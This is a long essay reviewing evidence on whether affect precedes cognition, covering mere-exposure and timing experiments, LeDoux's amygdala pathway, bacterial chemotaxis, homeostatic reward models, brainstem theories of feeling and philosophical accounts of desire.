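Zajonc's best-known evidence concerns mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Most theorists thought people came to like a thing because they got to know it better, as a listener enjoys a piece of music more once she can anticipate what comes next. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, tested whether liking would still grow if people could not recognise what they had seen.

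Each of 24 volunteers saw one of two sets of ten irregular black octagons, with every shape appearing five times for one millisecond in dim light. The volunteers then saw pairs of octagons, one old and one new, with each pair shown for one second. For each pair, they said which shape they liked better and which they had seen before.

The volunteers picked the old shape as the familiar one 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Even volunteers who were sure which shape they had seen were right only 45 per cent of the time. But they liked the old shape better 60 per cent of the time. Half the volunteers had seen one set of shapes and half the other, so this preference did not arise simply because the old shapes were prettier.

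Zajonc's argument from this result runs roughly as follows:

1. If exposure makes us like a thing by making us know it better, people who have come to prefer a shape should also be able to recognise it.
2. The volunteers preferred the old shapes but could not recognise them.
3. Liking can therefore grow without the knowledge that the standard theory requires.
4. This suggests that affect comes from a partly separate system, which can respond before recognition has taken place.

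The experiment supports the third step much better than the fourth. Two systems can be independent without one being faster. The volunteers took 2.76 seconds on average to say which shape they liked and 2.97 seconds to say which they had seen, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

### What the volunteers could not do

"Recognise" can also mean either identifying what something is or remembering having seen it before. A man opening a kitchen drawer can identify a spoon without knowing whether he used that particular spoon yesterday. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's volunteers failed only at remembering. During the test they had a full second to look at each shape and could see that it was an octagon. The claim that liking comes before recognition is about identifying things, which the experiment did not test.

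The volunteers' preference depended on perceiving the octagons and on a memory of them that the volunteers could not report. Old and new octagons differed only in their outlines and in whether the volunteer had seen them before. To favour the old ones, a volunteer's visual system must have registered something about each outline, stored it, and responded differently when the same outline returned.

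The fluency explanation of mere exposure describes how such a memory could produce liking. The visual system processes a shape slightly more easily the second time. The viewer notices that one shape is easier to take in but does not know why, and if asked which she likes, she takes the ease as a sign of liking. If asked which she has seen before, she may search for a memory of the occasion, find none, and guess. On this account, perception comes before liking and causes it.

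If the fluency explanation is right, the same ease of processing might influence other judgements too. George Mandler and his colleagues reported in 1987 that people tended to choose the old shape whether they were asked which looked brighter or which looked darker. But in 1998 John Seamon and his colleagues found no effect on judgements of brightness or darkness, only on liking and disliking. This suggests that affective judgements are especially sensitive to earlier exposure. Seamon's result is compatible with some versions of the fluency explanation and with Zajonc's view that affect has a system of its own. Neither result shows that people can like a shape before their visual system has processed it.

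### Lazarus and the word "cognition"

Richard Lazarus defended the opposite position, that no emotion occurs without cognition. *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (Lazarus, 1991) distinguishes knowledge from appraisal, the evaluation of what the known facts mean for one's own well-being. His evidence included experiments in which babies are coaxed across a sheet of glass above an apparent drop. Babies show fear of the drop only once they have begun to crawl. Lazarus inferred that they must first learn by moving about that they could fall and be hurt.

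Lazarus replied to Zajonc that appraisal can be automatic and unconscious. Someone who jumps back from a snake has evaluated it as a danger without reasoning about it, and Lazarus counted that evaluation as cognition. He made the same argument against the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who had written that the brain can work out the emotional significance of a stimulus without help from cognition. Lazarus considered working out the significance of anything to be cognition, however primitive and hasty.

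Allowing appraisals to be unconscious protects Lazarus's theory from Zajonc's examples, but it also makes the theory very hard to test. Cocaine seems to produce euphoria by acting directly on brain chemistry. Lazarus suggested that the drug may instead make people feel energetic and powerful, and that they become euphoric because they then appraise their situation more favourably. He wanted a demonstration that drugs can change mood without any appraisal, but if appraisals can be unconscious, it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that none had occurred.

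Zajonc's use of "cognition" caused the opposite problem, because it made the word too narrow. The octagon experiment shows that liking does not need a memory that people can report, but people can't report most of what their visual system does either. If "cognition" covers only what people can report, affect without cognition is easy to find, but most vision also happens without cognition.

Leventhal and Scherer (1987), in *The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition*, concluded that the dispute was "largely one of definition". If cognition means forming and using representations, conscious or not, then the octagon preference probably involves cognition, because it depends on a stored trace of a particular outline. But a rat without a forebrain gapes at a bitter taste, and it may do so without representing what it has tasted, so this definition does not by itself prove Lazarus right. Lazarus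 preferred to restrict appraisal to learned evaluations, which would exclude such a reflex.

However the terms are defined, it is a factual question whether the brain registers a snake as bad before recognising it as a snake.

### Timing the two judgements

According to a footnote in Zajonc's *Feeling and Thinking*, Nakashima tested this in 1909 by timing people as they compared pitches, colours and temperatures, and as they said which they preferred. Preferences were no faster, so Nakashima disagreed with Wundt's view that feeling comes first. Zajonc objected that the judgements were not equally difficult. People can see a tiny difference between two blues and have no preference between them, so they will be slow to choose a favourite. This objection is fair and applies to every later experiment of this kind, including any in which preferences are faster.

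Nummenmaa, Hyona and Calvo (2010), in *Semantic Categorization Precedes Affective Evaluation of Visual Scenes*, measured eye movements, which are much faster than pressing a key. They flashed two scenes at once, away from where the volunteer was looking. One task was to look towards the scene with an animal in it, and the other was to look towards the pleasant or the unpleasant scene. People could do both reliably in under 220 milliseconds, but they were always faster at finding the animal. Categorising a scene was also faster than judging its pleasantness when volunteers looked directly at a single scene and pressed a key. They also needed to see a scene for longer to judge its pleasantness accurately than to judge what it showed.

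*Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (2015), by Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues, reports five experiments with 178 people that added a strict check on what the volunteers had seen. The first used pictures of puppies, kittens, snakes, spiders, desserts and rotten food. Each picture appeared for 10, 40 or 80 milliseconds, followed at once by a jumbled pattern to cut short its processing. Volunteers judged whether the picture was pleasant in one block of trials and whether it showed an animal in another. After every trial, many also rated how much they had seen on a four-point scale, from nothing at all to a clear view. The second experiment used happy and fearful faces, and the third compared broader and narrower categories.

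| Experiment | Judgement | Average time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animal or object | 762 |
| 1 | Pleasant or unpleasant | 833 |
| 2 | Male or female | 669 |
| 2 | Happy or fearful | 789 |
| 3 | Snake or spider | 637 |
| 3 | Animal or object | 836 |
| 3 | Pleasant or unpleasant | 884 |
| 3 | Emotional or neutral | 903 |

When volunteers reported seeing nothing, they were guessing in both the recognition and the pleasantness tasks. On trials in the third experiment where they had caught only a glimpse, they could tell snakes from spiders 73 per cent of the time, but got pleasantness right only 58 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. If evaluation needed less information than recognition, as Zajonc thought, they should have done better on pleasantness. In the last two experiments, a briefly shown picture influenced the response to whatever came next only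 when people had been at least partly aware of the picture.

The check on awareness also weakens some older evidence for unconscious emotion. Many earlier studies had assumed that nobody could see a masked picture shown for 33 milliseconds. In the first experiment, Lähteenmäki and colleagues found that people sometimes glimpsed pictures shown for only 10 milliseconds.

They also concluded that evaluation depends on recognition, partly because people in the first experiment were slow to evaluate the same pictures they were slow to categorise. That is weaker evidence, because some pictures may just be harder to see, which would slow both judgements. There was no such relationship for faces. The gap between the two kinds of judgement also varied considerably with the category. In the third experiment, telling animals from objects took almost as long as judging pleasantness, whereas telling snakes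 from spiders was far quicker than either.

### When the order changes

Lai, Hagoort and Casasanto (2012), in *Affective Primacy vs. Cognitive Primacy*, argued that neither affective nor cognitive judgements are always faster. They mixed photographs of scenes with words such as "bunny" and "murderer". One group of Dutch students judged whether each word was positive or negative, while another judged whether it named an animal or a human. Both groups judged the photographs as pleasant or unpleasant in one half of the session and as indoor or outdoor in the other. The word judgements supplied the context and the photograph judgements were the test. A second experiment reversed these roles.

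For words, which judgement was faster depended on the context. Students in the affective context, who were judging the pleasantness of the photographs, were quicker to say whether a word was positive than whether it named a human, and the other group showed the opposite pattern. The effect of context remained reliable in a stricter analysis, but only the second group's difference was reliable on its own. For photographs, both groups judged pleasantness faster, by 132 milliseconds in the affective context and 36 milliseconds in the other, but the effect of context was not reliable in the stricter analysis.

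These results refute the rule that people always categorise a scene before they evaluate it, at least if the rule covers any kind of category. But they don't show that people evaluated the photographs before recognising what was in them. A viewer can be upset by a picture of a car crash without considering whether it is outdoors, but may still have to recognise that it is a crash. Indoor or outdoor was therefore the wrong category for testing whether evaluation depends on recognition. Lai and colleagues point out that an experimenter can easily choose judgements that favour either side. A person's sex may be easier to see than their expression in a photograph taken from far away, but harder in a close-up.

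Most of these experiments are also limited because they time judgements rather than feelings. A volunteer can classify a photograph of a puppy as pleasant without feeling any pleasure, and she might feel something before she can press the key. In work published in 2022, Rainer Reisenzein and Philipp Franikowski compared how quickly people reported recognising a picture's content with how quickly they reported a feeling about it. Recognition was again faster. Reporting a feeling also takes time, so the comparison does not directly measure when the feeling began, but it makes it less likely that the earlier results arose only because people were judging the pictures without feeling anything.

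### A short cut to the amygdala

The remaining case for the timing claim comes from anatomy. LeDoux found that rats could still learn to fear a tone after he had destroyed their auditory cortex. Signals could apparently travel directly from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that is important in fear. He proposed that this "low road" gives a fast, crude warning while the slower "high road" through the cortex identifies the object. On this account, if you jump back from a stick that looks like a snake, the low road triggers the jump before the high road identifies the stick.

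In human vision, the proposed low road runs from the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, to the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, and then to the amygdala. Lähteenmäki and colleagues set out two main objections. The first is that one part of the pulvinar receives signals from the colliculus and a different part sends signals to the amygdala, and anatomists had not described a connection between them. The second is that the amygdala responds later than the visual cortex, which counts against the claim that the low road is faster. In monkeys, the visual cortex first responds after 35 to 85 milliseconds, depending on the area, and the amygdala after about 100 to 200. Recordings from inside human brains show the visual cortex responding to particular kinds of object at about 100 milliseconds, and the amygdala responding to emotional pictures at about 200.

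Newer evidence is more favourable to the low road. In 2016 Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the amygdalas of people with epilepsy and found responses to fearful faces after 74 milliseconds, earlier than the responses to fear in the visual cortex. The fast response depended on the blurry part of the image, as LeDoux's theory predicts. But it did not occur for upsetting scenes, so it cannot be a general system for evaluating whatever one sees. In 2019 Jessica McFadyen and colleagues used brain scans of hundreds of people to trace a likely path from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala. Researchers infer the path of nerve fibres in such scans from the movement of water, so the scans cannot prove that a signal crosses from one cell to the next.

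Even a response after 74 milliseconds may involve some recognition. To respond to fearful faces but not happy ones, the amygdala needs information that distinguishes them, such as how much of the white of the eye is showing. The brain might use this to detect a fearful face without identifying the person or what frightened them. This would support a narrow version of the timing claim, in which a crude evaluation of a few simple or important cues begins before detailed recognition. The timing claim is probably false as a general account of how people respond to what they see.

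The other three claims could hold even if things are recognised before they are liked. A child may recognise a wasp before she feels any fear of it, but after being stung she will notice wasps sooner the next summer and learn where they nest. The selection claim requires only this effect on later attention and learning, and the origin and dependence claims are not about the order of events within a single encounter.

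## Valence in simple organisms and in the brainstem

The origin claim is that valence evolved before representation and needs less of the brain than representation does. The first part can be tested in bacteria, which have no brain, and the second in animals and people who have lost most of the forebrain.

### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about 2 micrometres long and swims by rotating six to eight filaments called flagella. When these turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres, and an average tumble lasts a tenth of a second. Collisions with water molecules can turn a running cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds,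 so information about its earlier direction soon goes out of date.

Such a cell cannot find sugar by comparing its front end with its back end. As Berg (1988) explained, a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules at the front, so every new direction would seem to be the right one. It has to compare the present with the recent past. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the mechanism:

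1. An attractant, such as a sugar, binds to receptors in the cell's outer layers.
2. The receptors then inhibit an enzyme called CheA.
3. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which in that form makes the cell tumble. With CheA inhibited, the cell tumbles less and its run continues.
4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors. This restores CheA's activity, so tumbling returns to normal unless the concentration keeps rising.

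The methyl groups lag behind changes in the concentration outside, and this lag gives the cell its memory. In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, Segall, Block and Berg (1986) measured how far back this memory goes. Cells gave a positive weight to the concentration over the last second and a negative weight to the concentration over the three seconds before it, and responded to the difference. Mutants that could neither add nor remove methyl groups responded to the last second much as normal cells did, but did not compare it with the earlier seconds.

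The sugar clearly has valence for the cell, but it is less clear whether the cell also represents anything. The number of methyl groups on its receptors depends on the sugar concentration a few seconds earlier. The cell uses this number as a baseline for the current concentration, and in a damaged cell it can be wrong. If this counts as a representation, *E. coli* needs one to treat a rise in sugar as good. Its valence and its representation then belong to the same mechanism, so *E. coli* does not support the origin claim. *The cognitive cell* goes further and describes bacteria as having a "cognitive toolkit". A stricter reader can reply that the methyl groups only adjust the receptors' sensitivity, much as a pupil narrows in bright light without representing the light.

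Cells could be attracted to a chemical without this kind of memory. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites a simulation by Richard Goldstein and Orkun Soyer in which a mechanism that did not adapt could still guide cells towards an attractant, and evolved more easily than one that did. The simulation doesn't show that the first swimming cells worked this way, but if they did, valence came before this kind of memory.

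### Whether sugar means anything to a bacterium

Enactivists hold that mind grows out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, and that a bacterium's surroundings already have meaning for it. The biologist Francisco Varela developed this view, as did Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo after him. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A living cell continually rebuilds the parts it consists of, and it dies if it stops.
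2. Events can therefore be good or bad for the cell, as they cannot be for a pebble.
3. Sugar is food only relative to a metabolism that can use it.
4. A cell that adjusts its behaviour as its conditions get better or worse is therefore responding to sugar as food, and not just as a chemical.

James similarly argued that a polyp's need to survive makes some changes useful to it and others irrelevant. Thompson (2011) adds that a cell that rebuilds itself has purposes only if it can also monitor how well it is doing and regulate itself accordingly, an ability Di Paolo calls adaptivity.

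Critics can accept the third step and still object that the fourth uses the word "meaning" too loosely. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami argue in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that what glucose means to a bacterium does not reduce to its chemistry. But whether a key fits a lock also depends on more than the key, and the key means nothing to the lock. Enactivists can answer that a bacterium falls apart without food, whereas a lock stays intact without a key. This difference is a good reason to say that sugar is good *for* the bacterium, but it does not establish that the bacterium responds to sugar because it is good.

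A 1969 experiment by Julius Adler, described by Egbert, makes that second claim doubtful for *E. coli*. Adler found that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and is not attracted to some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules whether or not those molecules benefit the cell. Other bacteria fit the enactivist argument better. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* is attracted to certain sugars only if it can metabolise them, so its behaviour depends on what the sugar does for it. Later work suggests that *E. coli* also has a mechanism of this sort, because strains without the usual machinery still show some attraction.

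Egbert compared the two kinds of mechanism in a computer model of a cell that could die from too little or too much food. Cells that responded only to their surroundings, or only to their own metabolism, died in some conditions that they could have survived. Cells that switched between the two mechanisms survived in more conditions.

The difference also matters for representation, because a cell with separate receptors may pursue something useless, while a cell that detects sugar by using it can hardly be wrong about whether the sugar is usable. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory system partly decoupled from metabolism, and this decoupling also makes error possible. Behaviour that depends directly on metabolism is therefore the best candidate for valence without representation, though biologists do not know whether it is older than receptor-based behaviour.

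None of this shows that bacteria feel anything. Thompson (2025), in *Could all life be sentient*, points out that responding to a stimulus is conceptually different from feeling, unless the response is to pleasure or displeasure. The enactivist argument also supports the dependence claim more than the origin claim, because on this view meaning and value arise together.

### Reward as a return to balance

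Animals with brains have to look after many bodily needs at once. Keramati and Gutkin proposed a formula for turning these needs into a single reward in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They revived Hull's idea that an outcome is rewarding if it reduces a drive, and combined it with modern reinforcement learning. Each regulated quantity, such as energy or water, has a set point, which is its ideal level. Drive is the body's overall distance from its set points:

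D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, h₁ is the present level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how strongly a large shortage outweighs a small one. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a rat regulates only energy and water, and let n be 4 and m be 2. Drive is then the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the two gaps. A rat that is two units short of energy and one unit short of water has a drive of √(16 + 1), or 4.12. One unit of food reduces this to √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so the reward is 2.71.

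| Short of energy | Short of water | Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | One unit of food | 4.12 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 1 | One unit of water | 4.12 | 4.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 3 | One unit of food | 9.85 | 9.06 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | One unit of food | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

Under the formula, the same food is much less rewarding to a rat that is also very thirsty, and its reward is negative for a rat that has already eaten enough. This fits evidence that one need can suppress interest in another, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The formula also explains why very salty water could repel rats that had plenty of salt and attract them when they ran short. It need not conflict with Balleine's finding that hungry rats did not work harder for a food until they had eaten it while hungry, because a rat that learns only from the rewards it receives has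 to eat the food while hungry to discover the higher reward.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Without this discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a rat that nearly starved before eating would earn the same total as one that ate at once.

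The formula also needs an assumption about how the brain calculates reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses an estimate of what the food or drink will do, based on its taste and texture. They discuss an experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Hull's theory wrongly predicts that water sent to the stomach will be rewarding, because it reduces thirst just as well. The assumption also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes nutritious but has no calories.

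Such an estimate can be wrong, so it is a representation, although evolution may have built it in. If Keramati and Gutkin are right, even the reward of a drink of water depends partly on representing what water does. The formula does not require the animal to feel the reward.

### Whether a set point is already a goal

Regulation around a set point is goal-like, and even *E. coli* can do it. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* describes how the bacterium seeks an intermediate temperature and acidity with the same signalling system it uses to find food. For acidity, two kinds of receptor pull the cell in opposite directions and it settles where they balance, so no part of the cell has to store the preferred acidity.

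The set points in Keramati and Gutkin's formula may arise in the same way. Some physiologists think that body weight, for example, has a settling point rather than a set point, and stays steady because opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since a theorist can write a drive function for such a system and treat the function's lowest point as the set point. This defends the formula well, but it is a poor reason to regard a set point as a represented goal, because a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also reaches a lowest point without representing it.

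A hungry rat that has learned what a lever produces may have a represented goal, but a low energy level alone is not one. Bodily regulation therefore supports the view that valence can exist without represented goals, though it does not show that such goals come before cognition.

### What survives without the forebrain

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported in 1978 that rats licked at sweet tastes and gaped at bitter ones after surgeons had cut the connections between the brainstem and the forebrain. These rats also stopped swallowing sugar solution once they were full. Jacob Steiner had found similar reactions a few years earlier in newborn babies with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops. Sweet tastes relaxed their faces and bitter ones made them grimace.

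Valence in the brainstem is quite inflexible. Normal rats learn to reject a taste after it has been followed by illness just once, but Grill and Norgren's rats did not learn this. In 1986 Grill, Jay Schulkin and Flynn found that rats without a connected forebrain did not take more salt solution when they were short of salt. The brainstem can sort tastes into good and bad, but it seems to need the forebrain to change that sorting in response to illness or a shortage of salt.

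Animals that lose only the cortex, the outer layer of the forebrain, keep much of their behaviour. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats without most of their neocortex still eat, groom, swim, fight and mate, though often at the wrong time or place. They can learn simple associations between a cue and a response but have trouble learning about places and contexts. Young rats without a cortex also play vigorously. *Affect before diagnosis* describes a test in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had had only sham surgery. Twelve students mistook the rat without a cortex for the normal one, mostly because it seemed more engaged and more inclined to explore.

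Panksepp's demonstration shows that rats can behave in lively, apparently emotional ways without a cortex. It also shows that liveliness easily misleads observers, who could be just as wrong about what a rat feels. These rats keep forebrain structures such as the hypothalamus and the amygdala, so they do not rely on the brainstem alone.

The best-known human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker read more than 26,000 emails from an online group of their parents and carers. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account that the children were awake and responded to their surroundings. Other reports describe such children laughing, preferring certain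 pieces of music and distinguishing familiar people from strangers.

These observations are good evidence that some children with hydranencephaly have been wrongly described as unresponsive, but weaker evidence about what the brainstem can do alone. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that scans of children like these show some remaining cortex. Parents know their children better than a visiting doctor does, but they are also likely to notice and remember signs of recognition.

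### Theories that place feeling in the brainstem

Panksepp believed that such behaviour is felt. He argued that mammals share emotional systems beneath the cortex, including ones for fear, rage, play and seeking. Electrically stimulating these systems can produce coordinated emotional behaviour, and animals will work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. Panksepp inferred that the stimulation feels good or bad. This inference faces the objection already raised about Olds's rats, which might have wanted the current without liking it.

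Damasio's theory starts from bodily regulation. He thinks the most basic conscious states are feelings such as hunger, pain and discomfort from heat or cold, which inform a creature about the condition of its body, and that these depend heavily on the upper brainstem. Part of his evidence is a patient who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain. Some researchers consider this area of cortex essential for feeling. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reproduces an interview in which the patient was asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there. He replied that the interviewer must have gone blind and deaf. The paper acknowledges that his case refutes only the theory that the insula is essential, because he still had the rest of his cortex.

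*When does consciousness arise* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) assigns different jobs to two parts of the brainstem. The reticular activating system keeps the brain awake, and damage to it can cause coma. The periaqueductal gray, a column of cells in the midbrain, makes being awake feel pleasant or unpleasant. Animals with damage limited to this column stay awake but stop expressing emotion. Because both structures mature earlier than the cortex, Sal-Sarria and colleagues think a fetus probably has simple feelings by the third trimester.

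Damage to these structures shows that they are necessary for emotional behaviour, and perhaps for feeling, but not that they are sufficient. Losing one structure can disrupt a function that another produces. The fetal evidence does not show that the brainstem is sufficient either. Sal-Sarria and colleagues themselves describe connections between the thalamus and the cortex that are maturing from about 24 weeks, so a third-trimester fetus is not relying on its brainstem alone.

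Solms also argues that feelings evolved when animals became complex enough to have many competing needs, because an animal can tell from its feelings which need to attend to. *Consciousness at sea* discusses a related proposal by Walter Veit, who thinks that valence evolved as a common currency for choosing between actions. But Keramati and Gutkin's formula weighs several needs against each other, and a pocket calculator can compute it. Solms and Veit still have to explain why an animal that makes this comparison must feel anything.

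Merker's own theory also raises a problem for the origin claim. According to *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, he gives a central role to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines information from the senses and helps model the moving animal in its surroundings. On this account, the midbrain represents where things are as well as how good or bad they are. The midbrain may be far older than the mammalian cortex, but its age is no reason to think valence is older than representation.

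### Survival circuits and the case for the cortex

LeDoux agrees with Panksepp that mammals share ancient circuits for defence, feeding and other necessities. He calls these survival circuits and traces their origins to mechanisms like those bacteria use to avoid harmful chemicals. But he denies that activity in them amounts to fear or any other feeling. In his theory, a person feels afraid when the cortex represents that she is in danger, using information from survival circuits among other things.

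Eliza Bliss-Moreau claimed that most organisms other than plants probably have affect, because even bacteria approach food and avoid acid. *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion* criticises this claim. She cited LeDoux in support, although he had proposed the term "survival circuit" partly to stop people inferring feelings from such behaviour. Bliss-Moreau is right about bacteria if "affect" means only states with valence, but their swimming is very weak evidence of feelings.

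In 2016, LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine gave a practical reason for distinguishing defensive behaviour from felt fear. Researchers have often looked for anxiety drugs by testing whether they make rats less timid, but such drugs have been disappointing at relieving people's feelings of anxiety. We would expect this if the behaviour and the feeling depended on partly different circuits. Panksepp's supporters could reply that the researchers tested the wrong behaviour.

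The dispute continues. Horgan (2026), in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, reports that LeDoux recently co-authored a paper in *Neuron* criticising consciousness researchers for defining their subject carelessly. Cortical theories remain dominant, and Mudrik (2025) notes that all five theories in a 2022 debate relied mainly on the cortex. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* called the brainstem theory a minority view in 2020 but added that the evidence did not rule it out.

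The philosopher Matthias Michel makes the case for the cortex in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain*. He points to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they insist they cannot see. Children with hydranencephaly might likewise smile or cry without feeling anything. Solms answers that vision can be unconscious but feelings cannot, so researchers should have started with feelings. A feeling is felt by definition, but that does not settle whether a child without a cortex smiles because of a feeling or because of an unfelt process with the same outward effects.

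Michel has said he would be very surprised, and would reconsider his view, if stimulating deeper parts of the brain restored the sensation of pain in a person who had lost it through damage to the cortex. He and the neurophysiologist Daniel Freeman, who favours the deeper structures as the source of pain, have proposed stimulating them through the skull with focused ultrasound. Such an experiment would provide better evidence than more films of behaviour, because an adult could report whether the pain had returned.

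### Emotions that need concepts

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, rejects the idea that fear and anger each have their own inherited circuit. She distinguishes emotions from affect, and *Affect, desire and interpretation* summarises her view of affect as a rough sensation of the body's inner state that varies in how pleasant and how arousing it is. In her theory, an emotion arises when the brain uses concepts learned from experience to interpret this sensation in context. The brain may interpret a churning stomach as hunger in a bakery, anxiety in a hospital waiting room, or longing at an airport.

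Panksepp's best evidence against Barrett is that stimulating different parts of the brain produces different kinds of behaviour, such as attack or flight. Barrett can accept this and still deny that attack is the same as anger, since an angry person may sulk, joke or write a letter. Her view of emotions is also compatible with much of the origin claim, because it allows a creature without emotion concepts to have affect. *The Criticality of Consciousness* groups her work with Damasio's and Solms's as theories that make feeling the basis of consciousness.

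However, if affect is a sensation of the body, it can misrepresent the body. A person may feel exhausted when their muscles have plenty of energy left, or hungry soon after a large meal. The same follows from Damasio's theory, because he too thinks a creature learns about the state of its body through feelings. On both theories, felt affect could be older than language, reasoning and perhaps the cortex, but it could not be older than representation, because it would itself be a way of representing the body.

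## Whether wanting something requires representing it

If a feeling of hunger represents the state of the body, then even hunger involves cognition. A more general argument leads to the same conclusion about goals:

1. To pursue a goal is to act because one represents an outcome.
2. Representing something is cognition.
3. So no goal comes before cognition.

This is true of represented goals. But someone who believes that goals come first can also count a bacterium's goal-like swimming as pursuing a goal, so the two sides are so far just using the word "goal" differently.

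Emotional behaviour raises a more serious doubt. A man who kicks a jammed printer can represent outcomes, but it is hard to say what outcome he is trying to achieve. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* (Wiegman, 2020) defines a goal as a single representation that both guides the choice of behaviour and determines what would count as success. Anger might make kicking attractive without specifying any result that would satisfy it. If so, even people sometimes act on motives that are not goals, and the argument does not apply to those motives.

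Whether representing something counts as cognition depends on how broadly one defines cognition. In a 2007 abstract listed by PhilPeople, the psychologist Agnes Moors defines cognitive processes as those that use representations to connect inputs with outputs when the connection varies. On that definition, the premise that representing is cognition holds, and a fixed reflex need not involve cognition. It is less obvious that a desire is a representation.

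### Direction of fit

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957). Suppose a shopper's list includes butter, but her bag contains margarine. The mistake is in the bag if she was using the list to decide what to buy, but in the list if she wrote it afterwards to record what she had bought. Philosophers say that the two lists have opposite directions of fit. A belief is like the record because it should match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world has to change to match it.

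Michael Smith explained the difference between belief and desire by what happens when each doesn't match the world. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will normally stop believing it when she looks and sees none, whereas someone who wants milk to be there will go on wanting it and be inclined to buy some. This fits the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* summarises as the view that motivation always requires desire. On this view, knowing where to buy milk doesn't lead someone to go to the shop unless she wants something there.

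Direction of fit is a problem for the argument that cognition comes first. If a representation has to be able to be wrong about something, a desire is not a representation, because an empty fridge does not make the desire for milk mistaken. But wanting milk still involves a representation of milk, just as the word "butter" stands for butter both on a shopping list and on a detective's list of what the shopper buys. On the Humean view, anyone who acts on a desire also needs a belief about how to satisfy it, and that belief can be wrong.

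The most widely held theory of desire defines it partly in terms of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with a simpler version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition implies that a bacterium desires sugar and that a woman who stutters desires to stutter. To avoid these results, most philosophers who hold this kind of theory say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about.

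Dennis Stampe objected that a belief can have this effect without any desire. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may find himself serving that way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by treating a desire as a state whose biological function is to bring something about. Since their definition does not mention belief, it allows for simple creatures that want things without believing anything.

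### Whether we want things because they seem good

Anscombe thought that wanting something involves seeing something desirable in it. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but insists that he has no reason and sees nothing good about it, we don't understand him. Stampe and Graham Oddie later argued that to desire something is for it to appear good, which would make desire a kind of cognition. Something can appear good to a person who doesn't believe it is, just as a stick in water can appear bent to someone who knows it is straight.

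David Lewis argued in 1988 that a desire cannot simply be a belief that something is good, at least in standard decision theory. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will rain tomorrow and, independently, a 1/2 chance that rain would be good. If her desire for rain equals her belief that rain would be good, its strength is 1/2. A reliable friend then tells her that either it will rain, or rain would be good, or both. This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities. Rain would be good in two of the remaining three, so her belief rises to 2/3. But in decision theory, how much she wants rain depends only on the possibilities in which it rains. Her friend has not ruled out any of those, so her desire stays at 1/2.

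Huw Price replied that her desire should match the probability that rain would be good *given that it rains*, and that this probability also stays at 1/2. Stampe and Oddie avoid Lewis's argument in another way, because a thing can appear good to someone who does not believe it is good.

Animals are a greater difficulty for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Stampe and Oddie could say that escape appears good to a rat in some very simple way. But if the only evidence for this appearance is that the rat runs, the appearance does not explain the running.

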